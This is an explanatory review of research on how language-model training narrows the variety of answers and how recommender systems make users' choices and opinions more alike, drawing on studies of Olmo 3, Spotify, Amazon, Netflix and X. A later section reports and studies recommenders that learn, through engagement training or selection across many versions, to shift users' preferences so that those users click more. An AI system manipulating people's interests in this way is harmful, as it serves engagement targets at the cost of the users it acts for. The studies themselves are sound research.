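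For comparison, Jiang and colleagues gave the similarity of answers to unrelated requests, which was between 0.1 and 0.2. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same request would be more similar than that. They measured pairs of answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, and found a typical similarity of 0.70 to 0.72. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs exceeded 0.8, compared with 61% of all same-request pairs in one of Jiang and colleagues' tests. So the models do repeat ideas, but much of the measured similarity comes from answering the same request.

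Neither team had a set of human answers to compare with the models' answers. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. People have used that image since ancient Greece, and a human sample might favour it too. The researchers ran a small pilot with paid participants, but dropped it because they suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

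### Whose values the answers express

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) compared models' answers with US opinion polls and found that some models trained on human feedback leaned left.

In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) made a broader comparison by surveying 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 everyday requests and chose their preferred answer to each from four options. Many of the answers differed along one of two dimensions from research on global values: traditional versus secular values, and concern for security versus self-expression. For example, someone who tells a chatbot about a bereavement might prefer an answer that draws on their faith, or one that doesn't mention religion.

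People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. In English, 21 language models gave answers that were almost all secular and self-expressive, and they matched the preferences of only 41% of people. The researchers took the lowest score that any model reached on each dimension and counted everyone at or above both. This covers the models' combined range, so a single model would usually match fewer people.

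This narrow range also limits what feedback can correct, because raters can only choose among the answers that a model has produced. When Zhang, Milli and colleagues sampled four answers to a request in the usual way, only 15% of the sets included a traditional answer and 30% included one that stressed security. Models trained on comparisons of answers sampled this way learned the missing preferences poorly. So did models trained on the PRISM dataset, even though its raters were demographically balanced and its answers came from 21 models.

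The researchers then asked a single model to write four answers "that represent diverse values". The shares rose to 60% and 53%, and all four training methods they tested learned the preferences much better. They used this approach to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. Feedback can therefore preserve a narrow range of views without a majority outvoting a minority, because even a representative panel of raters can't choose views that are missing from the answers they see.

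### Which stage of training removes the variety?

Researchers need copies of a model from before and after each stage of training to find where variety disappears. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) uses Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published such copies. The developers started with a base model, which had only learned to predict text, and trained it to imitate example answers. They then used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. Finally, they rewarded the model for correct results.

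The researchers generated 16 answers to each request in 15 sets of tasks and measured how much the answers varied in meaning. The table shows how this variety changed at each stage, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

| Version of Olmo 3 | Imitation | Preference pairs | Rewards | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think, which reasons in writing before it answers | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
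| Instruct, which answers directly | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero, trained with rewards only | none | none | −7 | 93% |

In both full versions, the largest loss came before the model was trained on any preference pairs. By then, Think had trained on 2.3 million examples written by just two other models. Instruct started from Think's first stage and then trained on examples from a wider range of sources, which restored about 40% of the lost variety. Some of that recovery may come from the retraining itself, but the pattern suggests that narrow synthetic data is a major cause of the loss.

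Preference training also had a large effect on Instruct, removing 23 of the remaining 62 points, or more than a third. The preference pairs were synthetic or judged by a GPT model, so this is not evidence about pooled user ratings. It does show that preference training can reduce variety even when the preferences don't come from a crowd of people.

Other studies attribute more of the narrowing to preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises earlier work in which RLHF produced less varied outputs than imitation did. In another study it describes, imitation preserved variety but DPO reduced it, after which 40% to 79% of questions in one test received answers with only one meaning. These results don't necessarily conflict with those from Olmo 3, because *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that imitation can make a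 model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping, because base models make many mistakes. Karouzos and colleagues measured how much narrowing remained when they counted only correct answers. It was less than 10% of the total loss on one set of programming problems, but 83% on a test of following instructions. In story writing, variety fell by 63%, but an AI judge preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The models trained only with rewards kept most of their variety, but solved 50% to 61% of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

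Questions about values have no list of correct answers to check against. On requests from PRISM, many of which concern contested topics, Think's answers had 78% less variety than the base model's. The measure doesn't show which perspectives disappeared, or whether the answers merely became more alike in wording and structure.

### Do human raters prefer the familiar?

The sharpening formula explains how training can make an answer that raters only slightly prefer account for nearly all of a model's outputs. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) propose that raters so often prefer conventional answers because people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to read.

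One study used 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset of human ratings, with both answers in each pair rated equally correct. Raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a base model assigned its wording a higher probability. This is direct evidence about human judgements, but equally correct answers can still differ in quality. For example, the more predictable answer may also have been clearer.

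If raters do have this bias, its effect on training is easy to derive. Suppose a reward model adds a bonus of a × ln(reference probability) to each answer's score, where the reference probability is how often the reference model gives that answer. For two equally useful answers, the gap in reward is then a × ln(reference odds). With b as the penalty weight, as before, training ends at

new odds = reference odds^(1 + a/b).

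If a is 0.5 and b is 0.1, the exponent is 6. A joke that the model used to tell 60% of the time, against 40% for an equally good one, would then appear 92% of the time, even if nobody preferred it for its content. These values are only an illustration, because *Verbalized Sampling* estimated the bias from the average probability of each word or word fragment, while the formula uses the probability of a whole answer.

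### The lighthouse keeper called Elias

Models might also resemble each other because they learned from much the same text. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, tested this explanation. They collected 20,000 stories by asking four models from four developers to write a story, without further instructions. A lighthouse appeared in 51% of the stories, a character called Elias in 26.5%, and at least one word from a set of 11 in 88.3%.

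The name Elias occurred about 2,400 times per million words in these generated stories, compared with about three in published novels and four in web fiction. The models were therefore not simply reproducing the frequencies in their training text. In stories used in the later stages of Olmo 3's training, the name occurred 53 times per million words, still far below the rate in the generated stories. Fewer than 4% of those training stories contained any of the 11 words.

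The share was 3% in the examples for imitation, 8% in the preference data and 11% in the data for the reward stage. This suggests that preference training is the cause, but does not establish it. Hamilton and Mimno counted only the preferred story in each pair. If the rejected stories contained as many lighthouses, the preferences would not have trained the model to write more of them. They also did not retrain a model without these stories to see whether Elias would disappear.

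*The Last Fingerprint* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 used 9.1 em dashes per 1,000 words even when told to avoid them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama used none. Similar models trained on shared text would be expected to have similar habits, so the difference suggests that developers' later choices matter, including example answers and default instructions as well as feedback.

A test of pooling itself would train three copies of one model on the same pairs of answers and vary only the labels, using one person's picks for the first copy, many people's for the second and random picks for the third. None of these studies did this. Pooled feedback probably contributes to narrower answers, given human raters' apparent taste for familiar text and the known effects of preference training, but how much it contributes is unknown.

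### When many people use the same assistant

Uniform answers matter more if people adopt them in their own work. In an online experiment reported in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) gave some short-story writers access to ideas from a language model. Readers rated those stories as more creative, better written and more enjoyable, so each writer had a reason to use the model, but the stories were also more alike.

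Later studies support a modest effect, though not in every setting. De Rooij and Biskjaer (2026), in *Does generative AI make us think alike?*, combined 61 results from 19 studies of creative work and found a small but statistically significant loss of variety. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students with access to AI put a good deal of its text into their essays, but the essays did not become more similar.

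Effort may explain some of these differences. *Human-AI Interactions and Societal Pitfalls* (Castro, Gao and Martin, 2023) models a person who can accept an assistant's default output, spend time explaining what she wants, or do the work herself. She chooses the option that minimises the sum of her effort and the mismatch between the result and her taste.

In a simplified version, seven people prefer styles at −6, −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 and 6 on a scale from plain to ornate, and the assistant's default is 0. Each person's loss from a mismatch is the square of the distance between the output and their preferred style. Explaining their taste adds a loss of 4 and moves the output halfway to their preference, while writing the text themselves means a loss of 12.

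The people at −2, 0 and 2 accept the default. Those at −4 and 4 explain what they want and get −2 and 2. Those at −6 and 6 write their own text. The variance of the seven texts falls from 16 to about 11.4, although nobody's taste has changed and everyone has chosen sensibly. The people between the most typical and the most unusual give up the most style, as Castro and colleagues also find in their full model.

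Castro and colleagues then let the assistant learn from these outputs. Its estimate of the variety people want becomes too low, so getting an unusual style takes more effort, and more people settle for something close to the default. The researchers call this a "death spiral", but it can slow or reverse. As outputs become more uniform, some people describe what they want in more detail or stop using the assistant, which adds variety to the next round of data.

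The model shows that such a spiral is possible, but not how fast it would run. The experiments in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) support the model's assumption about effort. Rewards for originality made people's stories more varied, and in the larger of the two studies the effect was stronger among those who used AI. Participants changed much of the AI's wording, but their final stories were still more alike in structure and style than stories written without AI. The experiments cover short tasks, so they can't show whether people's own messages and habits change over months of use.

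### Can users get the variety back?

A common reply is that the variety is still in the model, and users only need to ask for it. *Verbalized Sampling* proposes a simple way to do this, such as asking for five jokes about coffee, each with its probability, instead of one. In creative writing, this method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied and recovered about two thirds of the base model's variety.

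Asking for probabilities may not be what increases variety. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared *Verbalized Sampling* with simply asking for many answers. On a set of simple questions, 50 answers from GPT-4o reached a coverage score of about 90% with the plain request, but 69% with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt. Whether or not the probabilities help, these results count against the conclusion of Karouzos and colleagues that changes after training cannot solve the problem alone. They had tested only whether variety returned when a model skipped its written reasoning, not when someone asked it for several answers.

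How much a prompt appears to increase variety also depends on how variety is measured. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to avoid clichés or to write as a poet known for startling images, one measure of variety, based on numerical representations of the answers, more than tripled. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%. But the effective number of distinct ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, a difference that could be due to chance. Much of the apparent gain may therefore have come from changes in wording.

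Skilled prompting can improve substance too. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) compared 6,875 essays and found that AI made some features of their structure more uniform. With a more specific prompt, the same AI model made the depth of argument more varied instead of less. But in Castro and colleagues' model, the users who accept the default are those for whom a better prompt isn't worth the effort, so a remedy that depends on extra effort will mostly fail to reach them.

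A list of answers may also give each user more variety without increasing variety across users, as when a million people ask for five jokes and all receive the same five. Developers could address this by giving users different starting points. *Diverse AI personas can mitigate the homogenization effect in human-AI collaborative ideation* applies that idea to Doshi and Hauser's experiment, using ten AI personas to generate 300 story plots.

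Newer models scored higher in Wright and colleagues' study, but progress is uneven. Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) found in *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* that leading models still often reduce a large set of valid answers to a few standard ones. The models that wrote about Elias and his lighthouse were also recent, available in April 2026. Hamilton and Mimno used smaller models to save money, but observed that larger models from the same families wrote much the same stories.

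## Do recommender systems make their users more alike?

Recommender systems often make people's choices more alike. In simulations, the size of the effect varies greatly with the algorithm and the catalogue. In one large experiment, however, people who received personalised recommendations became less alike than people who saw a list of popular titles.

### How a recommendation becomes a preference

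On Netflix, recommendations account for 80% of nearly 97 billion hours of viewing, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026). Most of what the company knows about its viewers' tastes therefore comes from choices that its own system influenced.

Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2018), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, simulated what happens when developers train on such data. Each simulated user looks at a ranked list and picks the item with the highest value of

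expected enjoyment × position^(−0.8).

The second factor reflects people's tendency to click on items near the top of a list. It is 1 for the first item, 0.57 for the second and 0.16 for the tenth.

Suppose a woman expects to enjoy a travel film at 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and a thriller at 0.4. If the thriller is first in her list and the travel film second, the lower position reduces the travel film's value to 0.34, so she watches the thriller. When the developer retrains the system, that choice counts as evidence that she likes thrillers, and more of them move to the top of her list. Her history also looks more like those of thriller fans, so their choices affect her recommendations more. After several rounds, her record may show a steady taste for thrillers, though she would still rather watch travel films.

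Each recorded choice reflects both a person's taste and the influence of the list of recommendations they saw. Training that doesn't account for this influence treats the whole choice as evidence of taste. Chaney and colleagues call this problem algorithmic confounding.

### Measuring similarity and variety

The Jaccard index measures how much two people's choices overlap:

Jaccard index = number of items both people chose / number of items either person chose.

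If two people each read four books and have two of them in common, they read six different books between them, and their index is 2/6, or 0.33.

The Gini coefficient measures how unevenly choices fall across items. It is 0 if every item is equally popular and close to 1 if a few items take nearly all the choices, so a high value means low collective diversity. For n items,

Gini coefficient = sum of |x − y| over all ordered pairs of items / (2 × n² × average popularity),

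where x and y are the popularities of the two items in a pair.

*The Engagement-Diversity Connection* (Holtz, Carterette and colleagues) gives an example with four users and four items. At first, each user consumes a different item. A recommender then leads all four users to consume items A and B.

| | Items per person | Jaccard index of any two people | Gini coefficient of item popularity |
|---|---|---|---|
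| Before | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| After | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |

Each person's variety has doubled, while variety across the group has halved. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. *Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall*, a 2009 paper by Fleder and Hosanagar, had already shown in theory that it could happen.

The measures can also change independently. If two of the four users had each ended up with A and B, and the other two each with C and D, all four items would be equally popular and the Gini coefficient would still be 0, but each user would have exactly the same items as one other user.

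### More alike than their tastes require

Some similarity is desirable, since two people who love the same films should watch many of the same films. Chaney and colleagues therefore compared each recommender with an ideal one, which ranked items by how much each user would actually enjoy them. Shared tastes don't explain any overlap beyond what the ideal recommender produces.

Each simulated community had 100 users, whose tastes never changed. Ten new items appeared at each of 100 steps, and every user chose one item per step, never the same one twice. The researchers tested four common methods:

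- popularity ranking, which gives everyone the same list
- content filtering, which matches an item's tags to a user's history
- social filtering, which recommends what a user's friends chose
- matrix factorisation, a form of collaborative filtering that summarises each person and each item as a short list of numbers and looks for good matches

When the researchers trained each system only once, halfway through, users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, but the difference then disappeared. When they retrained it at every step after the tenth, all four methods made users more alike than the ideal did, whether users were paired with their closest match or at random. This extra similarity kept growing without making users enjoy their choices more.

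The users who lost the most enjoyment compared with what the ideal recommender would have given them had generally also grown more like their closest match. Chaney and colleagues suggest that a short list of numbers describes common tastes better than unusual ones, so a person with unusual tastes gets recommendations that suit someone else. This can't be the whole explanation, because the pattern appeared under every method, including those that don't compress tastes this way.

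In *T-RECS*, Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) rebuilt the simulation from its published description, without the original code, and ran each method 400 times instead of ten. Repeated retraining still made users much more alike than training once did. The original result is therefore unlikely to be due to a programming error or a few unlucky runs.

The second simulation is weaker evidence about real people because it keeps the main assumptions of the first. In the original version, users already know on average 98% of how much they will enjoy an item before choosing it. They therefore have little to learn from a recommender, whereas a real listener may discover a kind of music she didn't know existed. Chaney and colleagues also found in a preliminary test that the harm could be partly avoided by reweighting the training data to correct for the recommender's influence, which increased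 enjoyment and reduced similarity.

### Does each person's variety rise or fall?

In *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026) began with records of real behaviour instead of invented users. Their Amazon data covered 1,021 customers and 1,448 items, which appear to be product types, such as coffee, rather than individual brands. Their data from Last.fm, a music service, covered 366 listeners and 9,254 artists. They trained eight algorithms on the first months of each dataset, then simulated two more years, retraining them every month.

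In this simulation, a user follows the recommender with a fixed probability, called the adoption rate, and otherwise chooses alone. Someone who follows it picks one of 20 recommended items, usually one with a high score. Someone who chooses alone picks from a set in which 40% of the items are popular with everyone, 40% are the user's own past favourites and 20% are new to them. The chance of picking an item from this set is proportional to e^(appeal/t), where t is larger for more adventurous users. Leaving out a term that is the same for every item,

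appeal = G × ln(1 + s) + k / (1 + s) + random noise.

Here s is the item's popularity, k sets the size of a bonus for rare items, and G is the Gini coefficient of the user's own past choices. The researchers also used G to measure individual diversity. A low G means a person spreads their choices evenly over the items they have tried.

The researchers tested adoption rates of 0, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%. After two years, Last.fm users who followed more recommendations had clearly more varied histories. On Amazon the difference was small, and with some algorithms variety fell slightly at intermediate adoption rates. Four months earlier, the same team had compared final results in this way in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops* (Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues, 2025) and concluded that the feedback loop increases individual diversity.

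The 2026 study also tracked each run month by month, which changed the conclusion. Individual diversity fell over time with every algorithm, in both datasets and at every adoption rate. Following more recommendations gave users more diversity at the start but did not stop the decline. Suppose diversity falls from 0.7 to 0.5 among people who ignore recommendations, and from 0.8 to 0.6 among people who follow them. Comparing only the final values, 0.6 and 0.5, makes it look as if the recommender increased diversity, although it fell in both groups.

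The researchers go too far in calling the apparent rise "illusory". The users with an adoption rate of zero serve as a control group, and their variety apparently fell too, so recommendations cannot explain the decline that all the groups shared. Compared with them, users of most algorithms ended up with somewhat more variety.

The way the researchers modelled and measured choices probably explains part of the decline. In the formula for appeal, a higher G makes popular items more attractive, which tends to raise G further even without a recommender. A growing habit also registers as a loss of variety. A shopper who has bought coffee, soap and batteries once each has a G of 0. If she then buys coffee three more times and tries one new product, her G rises to 0.32, even though she has now bought four kinds of product instead of three.

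The formula also includes only popularity, rarity and chance, not how much each user likes particular items. Unlike Chaney and colleagues' simulation, this one cannot show whether users ended up worse off.

### Why the algorithm and the catalogue matter

The effects on the whole population differed much more between algorithms. On the Amazon data, SpectralCF, which looks for broad patterns in the network linking users to items, raised the Gini coefficient of item popularity from 0.71 with no adoption to 0.95 with full adoption. When adoption rose from 20% to 80%, coffee purchases rose by 36% and electrical outlet purchases fell by 86%. Under SpectralCF and two other algorithms, the average Jaccard index between users more than doubled from no adoption to full adoption.

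Some algorithms probably made users more alike than others did because they recommended less of the catalogue. In tests before the simulation began, SpectralCF's recommendations covered 1.7% of the Amazon items, or about 25 of them. The other two strongly homogenising algorithms covered 4% and 7%, while the remaining five covered between 39% and 71%. If an algorithm offers everyone the same few dozen items, people who follow it will become alike. Accuracy did not require such low coverage, because the algorithm that best predicted Amazon purchases also covered the most items.

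ItemKNN, a simple form of collaborative filtering, recommends items that often appear alongside those in a person's history. It directed some purchases towards less popular items. In the 2025 study, which used a larger sample of Amazon customers, full adoption of one algorithm raised the similarity between users by 110%, while full adoption of another lowered it by 33%.

On Last.fm, the average overlap between listeners rose by at most about 15%, and under ItemKNN it fell slightly. The Last.fm data contained about 25 artists per listener, compared with 1.4 items per Amazon customer, so any two listeners had less in common to begin with. The most popular music gained almost no new listeners, but existing listeners played it more often. Under SpectralCF, people also spread their plays more evenly over artists they already knew, so their measured diversity rose even though they discovered almost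 nothing new.

### Experiments on real platforms

Lee and Hosanagar (2017), in *How Do Recommender Systems Affect Sales Diversity?*, analysed a two-week experiment that a large retailer ran on its Canadian website in August 2013, with 1.14 million users and 82,290 products. About a tenth of the users saw products that other people had viewed along with the one on the page. Another tenth saw products that others had bought along with it, and the rest saw neither kind of recommendation.

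Both kinds of recommendation concentrated sales. Among people who saw the purchase-based kind, the most popular type of product made up 5.6% of all purchases, compared with 2.2% in the control group. The five most popular types together made up 14.5%, compared with 10.0%. The variety that each person bought did not clearly fall, and there was some evidence that people shopped more widely. On average, each of the top five types shared buyers with 52 other types, compared with 36 in the control group. Lee and Hosanagar conclude that the recommendations helped people explore, but that similar people explored the same products.

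Sales of niche products rose, but by less than those of popular products, so niche products lost market share. The recommender may therefore have been good for a small manufacturer's business even as it made the market more concentrated.

Holtz and colleagues found almost the opposite in an experiment with 852,937 Spotify subscribers in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, one group saw ten podcasts that a neural network had chosen based on their musical tastes. The other group saw the ten most popular podcasts among people of their gender, age group and country.

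The personalised list increased podcast streams by 29%. Among people who would have listened to podcasts with either list, it reduced the variety of categories each person heard by 11%. Variety here is measured by Shannon entropy, the logarithm of the diversity score that Wright and colleagues used for chatbots' claims. But listeners also became less like one another. A measure of how far their category mixes lay from the average mix rose by 6%, from 0.710 to 0.753.

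Holtz and colleagues suggest that differences in algorithms, settings and measures may explain the conflict with the retail result. The control groups also differed. The retailer's saw no recommendations, while Spotify's saw a popularity ranking, which steers everyone in a demographic group towards the same ten podcasts. In Chaney and colleagues' simulation, a popularity ranking made randomly paired users more alike than any other method did. Both results could therefore be right if personalised recommendations make people more alike than no recommendations would, but less alike than a popularity ranking would.

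Evidence from Netflix fits the comparison with bestsellers. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) modelled viewers' choices and checked the model with an experiment that randomly varied how many recommendations came from each category. It estimated that Netflix's current system leads to much more varied viewing than a popularity ranking or the matrix factorisation the company used ten years earlier. The field experiment in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* also tested improvements to an existing recommender, so it cannot show what people would watch without one.

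Even without recommenders, other sources such as radio would influence people's choices. *Follow the guides* (2021) compared people's music streaming histories with the programmes of popular French radio stations. The stations usually repeated songs more than the streaming users did, but often played more songs by less popular artists.

*Algorithmic Effects on the Diversity of Consumption on Spotify* (Anderson, Maystre and colleagues, 2020) studied the listening of more than 100 million subscribers. The researchers mapped songs so that those often appearing in the same playlists were close together, then measured how tightly each person's songs clustered. The music people chose themselves was typically much more varied than what they heard through recommendations, curated playlists and automatic radio. People whose listening became more varied over time tended to do so by relying less on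 algorithms.

This part of the study was observational, so it does not show that recommendations narrowed anyone's taste. Someone may start an automatic playlist because they want an hour of similar music. It also measured variety within each person's listening, not similarity between people. Still, it suggests that narrow listening could cost Spotify money. Among people who played the same number of songs, those with varied tastes were up to 25 percentage points less likely to leave the service.

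Neither two-week experiment gave a feedback loop much chance to develop. The retailer updated its algorithm every three days using data from the whole site, but 77% of the users in the experiment saw no recommendations, and their choices would have diluted any feedback. Spotify did not update its recommendations during the experiment, and it removed them once a user had played or followed a podcast. Holtz and colleagues therefore measured the effect of one fixed set of recommendations. That effect faded quickly after the experiment ended, which suggests that two weeks were too short to change people's habits but leaves open whether several years would.

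To test the loop itself, a company would have to give each group of users a separate system and train it only on that group's choices, much as the Music Lab kept separate download counts. That test would probably still miss slower changes in what is available. Chaney and colleagues point out that Netflix and Amazon use data on viewers' behaviour when they produce new content, so recommendations can eventually affect which films are made.

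### Growing alike and growing apart

Groups of users can move apart while the members of each group become more similar. The evidence that recommender systems make people alike is therefore compatible with the common criticism that they split people into "filter bubbles" with little in common.

Suppose four people all watch the evening news, and each also watches one programme that none of the others sees. Any two people share one of the three programmes they watch between them, so their Jaccard index is 1/3. A recommender then leads the first two to give up the news and watch each other's programme instead, and does the same with the other two. The index is now 1 within each pair and 0 between people from different pairs. The average over all six pairings is still 1/3, so a researcher who calculated only the average would find no change.

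Chaney and colleagues suggest that both problems may arise because a system relies too heavily on what it has already learned about its users and tries too few alternatives. Users all move towards the same items if the system learns mostly what is popular, and towards their own type if it learns to sort people into types. In the researchers' own simulation, users became more like both their closest match and randomly chosen people, so the population converged instead of splitting.

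The Spotify experiment does not show that listeners split into groups either. Its measure rises when people move away from the average, whether they gather into a few clusters or diverge individually. To distinguish these cases, researchers have to compare the overlap in listening within groups with the overlap between them. They should also define the groups in advance, because a search through enough listening histories will nearly always find some people who resemble one another.

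In 2021, Lucherini and colleagues noted that quantitative studies had found little evidence of filter bubbles, while ethnographic research had given the idea more support. This may be because the effects take time to appear and differ between platforms. They may also differ between people on the same platform. *Follow the guides* found that algorithmic and editorial recommendations could push the variety of people's listening in opposite directions, depending on the type of listener, and so it describes "filter niches" instead of bubbles.

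Measures of overlap also cannot show whether people agree. The four viewers in the example might hold the same opinions after they stop watching the same news, and two people with identical viewing histories might disagree about what they have seen.

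## Can a recommender change what its users value?

There are theoretical reasons to think a recommender could change people's views as well as what they watch. In a large experiment on the social network X, seven weeks of algorithmic recommendations moved some users' political opinions slightly to the right but had no detectable effect on their party loyalty.

### Why changing people can pay

Suppose a woman clicks on 50% of the cooking videos a service shows her and 30% of the political ones. Each political video she sees makes her five percentage points more likely to click on the next political one, up to 70%. A recommender trained to get the next click will show her cooking videos, and she will click on about 50 out of 100. A recommender trained to get the most clicks over all 100 videos will show her politics from the start. The first four political videos will get, on average, half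 a click less in total than four cooking videos would, but she will click about 68 times over the full 100.

Training reinforces whatever sequence of videos earns more clicks, and here that sequence changes her interests, even if nobody at the company wants her to care about politics.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out that a news recommender's predictions can also become more accurate because its audience changes. An outlet that publishes inflammatory articles may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderate readers away. This would make the average reader more extreme without changing anyone's mind. If the readers who stay are easier to predict, the recommender's accuracy rises.

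Training a recommender only on people's immediate responses is meant to ensure that it gains nothing from changing those people, but Krueger and colleagues found that this safeguard can fail. In one test, a simple program repeatedly chose whether to cooperate. Cooperating reduced its immediate reward by half a point but added one point to the next round's reward. The researchers trained the program only on its immediate reward, so it should have learned not to cooperate. With ordinary training, it almost never cooperated.

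The researchers then trained many copies of the program side by side and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. In large groups, the copies often cooperated. Those that had been cooperating tended to have higher rewards at each comparison, so they survived. A company that tries out several versions of its recommender for a few months and keeps the one with the best user retention selects in a similar way. It could end up with a version that changes people, even if it trained every version only on immediate clicks.

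In a simulated news service, this kind of selection made predictions more accurate, and users' interests drifted faster and further. Krueger and colleagues had built the drift into the simulation, where seeing an article always increased a user's interest in its topic, so the result shows how a training method can exploit such drift, but not how real readers respond to news. They also tried moving the copies between separate environments, so that no copy benefited from its own earlier choices. This largely solved the problem in the simple test, but did not work well in the news service.

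### Estimating the change before release

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that developers predict how a recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The method starts with records of the lists people saw and the items they chose. A neural network estimates a person's current preferences from this history, and a fixed formula converts those preferences into a probability for each possible choice. Because nobody can observe the preferences directly, the researchers adjust the network until the predicted choices match the recorded ones.

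A developer can then simulate a new recommender. The software generates a list, predicts the person's choice, adds that choice to the history and repeats. In the example above, a simulation based on records of people who had already seen many political videos could show the rise from 30% to 70% before the service tried the new recommender on anyone else.

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on 10,000 simulated histories of ten steps each, because they could check the estimates against the true preferences only in a simulation. The network did almost as well as a method that was given the exact rules for how the simulated users' preferences changed. A recommender trained for long-term engagement drove users towards one narrow set of preferences, and one trained for immediate engagement did the same to a lesser degree.

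The researchers deliberately chose a setting in which a recommender could gain engagement by changing users' preferences, because simulated users with certain preferences behaved more predictably and were therefore easier to engage. The paper acknowledges that real services may lack this property, and that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence occurs in practice.

### Seven weeks on X

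In 2023, X let its users choose between a chronological feed of posts from accounts they followed and an algorithmic feed that also included posts from other accounts. This let Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) run an experiment without the company's cooperation, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*. They paid active US users to stay on a randomly assigned feed for about seven weeks that summer. About 85% of the final sample of 4,965 people reported using their assigned feed always or most of the time.

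Before the experiment, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed, which was the default. Random assignment turned the algorithm off for some of them and on for some of the others, so the experiment tested both changes. The table shows the difference, in percentage points, between each of these groups and similar users who stayed on their original feed.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
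|---|---|---|
| Gives priority to issues important to Republicans, such as immigration and crime | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Considers the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows any conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

All four effects of switching the algorithm on were statistically significant, and none of the effects of switching it off were. Switching it on moved an index of all the questions about policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If attitudes follow a bell curve, this would move someone from the middle of the population to about the 55th percentile.

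Switching the algorithm off moved the index by only 0.02 standard deviations, and not towards more liberal views. This part of the experiment included 3,759 people, compared with 1,206 in the part that switched the algorithm on. Going by the published figures, the estimate for switching it off is precise enough to rule out a reversal a third as large as the shift from switching it on.

Neither change affected which party people supported or their affective polarisation, meaning their hostility towards the other party and its supporters. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these attitudes may be too rigid to change in a few weeks. Some of the opinions that did change reveal more about values than others. Giving more priority to crime comes close to a change in what a person values, but a lower opinion of Zelensky may just reflect different information. People were still using their assigned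 feeds when they took the final survey, so it can't show how long their new opinions lasted.

The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to test this difference reliably.

### Why switching an algorithm off may reveal nothing

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the one-way effect to the accounts people followed. Some participants installed a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common in both, at 33.0% and 32.0%, so the algorithmic feed leaned conservative only relative to what people had chosen to follow. It also contained more posts from political activists and less than half as many from news organisations.

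People who switched the algorithm on began to follow more conservative activists, which changed their chronological feeds too. By the end, the share of posts from conservative accounts in those feeds was nine percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had never switched. If the people who switched had gone back to the chronological feed, they would still have seen many of the posts that the algorithm had led them to.

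An experiment that only switches an algorithm off can miss such an effect. Suppose an algorithm moves every new user 0.12 standard deviations to the right in the first few weeks, and the accounts they start following keep them there. Years later, researchers switch it off for half of the users. Both halves stay 0.12 to the right, so the measured effect is zero, just as it would be if the algorithm had never influenced anyone.

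This may help to explain a null result from Facebook and Instagram. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) gave some users a chronological feed for three months around the 2020 US election. These users spent much less time on the platforms, saw more political and untrustworthy content and, on Facebook, saw less uncivil content. But their polarisation, political knowledge and other main attitudes did not change significantly. Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, argued in Stars and Stripes (2023), much like the objection above, that by the time the experiment began, thousands of users had already joined huge groups whose posts would fill a chronological feed too.

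The comparison group was also unusual. From early November 2020, Meta, which owns both platforms, introduced 63 emergency measures against false content for all users. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, cites an estimate that these measures cut the share of untrustworthy content in ordinary feeds by about 24%. So for part of the study, researchers compared a chronological feed with an algorithmic one that Meta had just changed to reduce false content.

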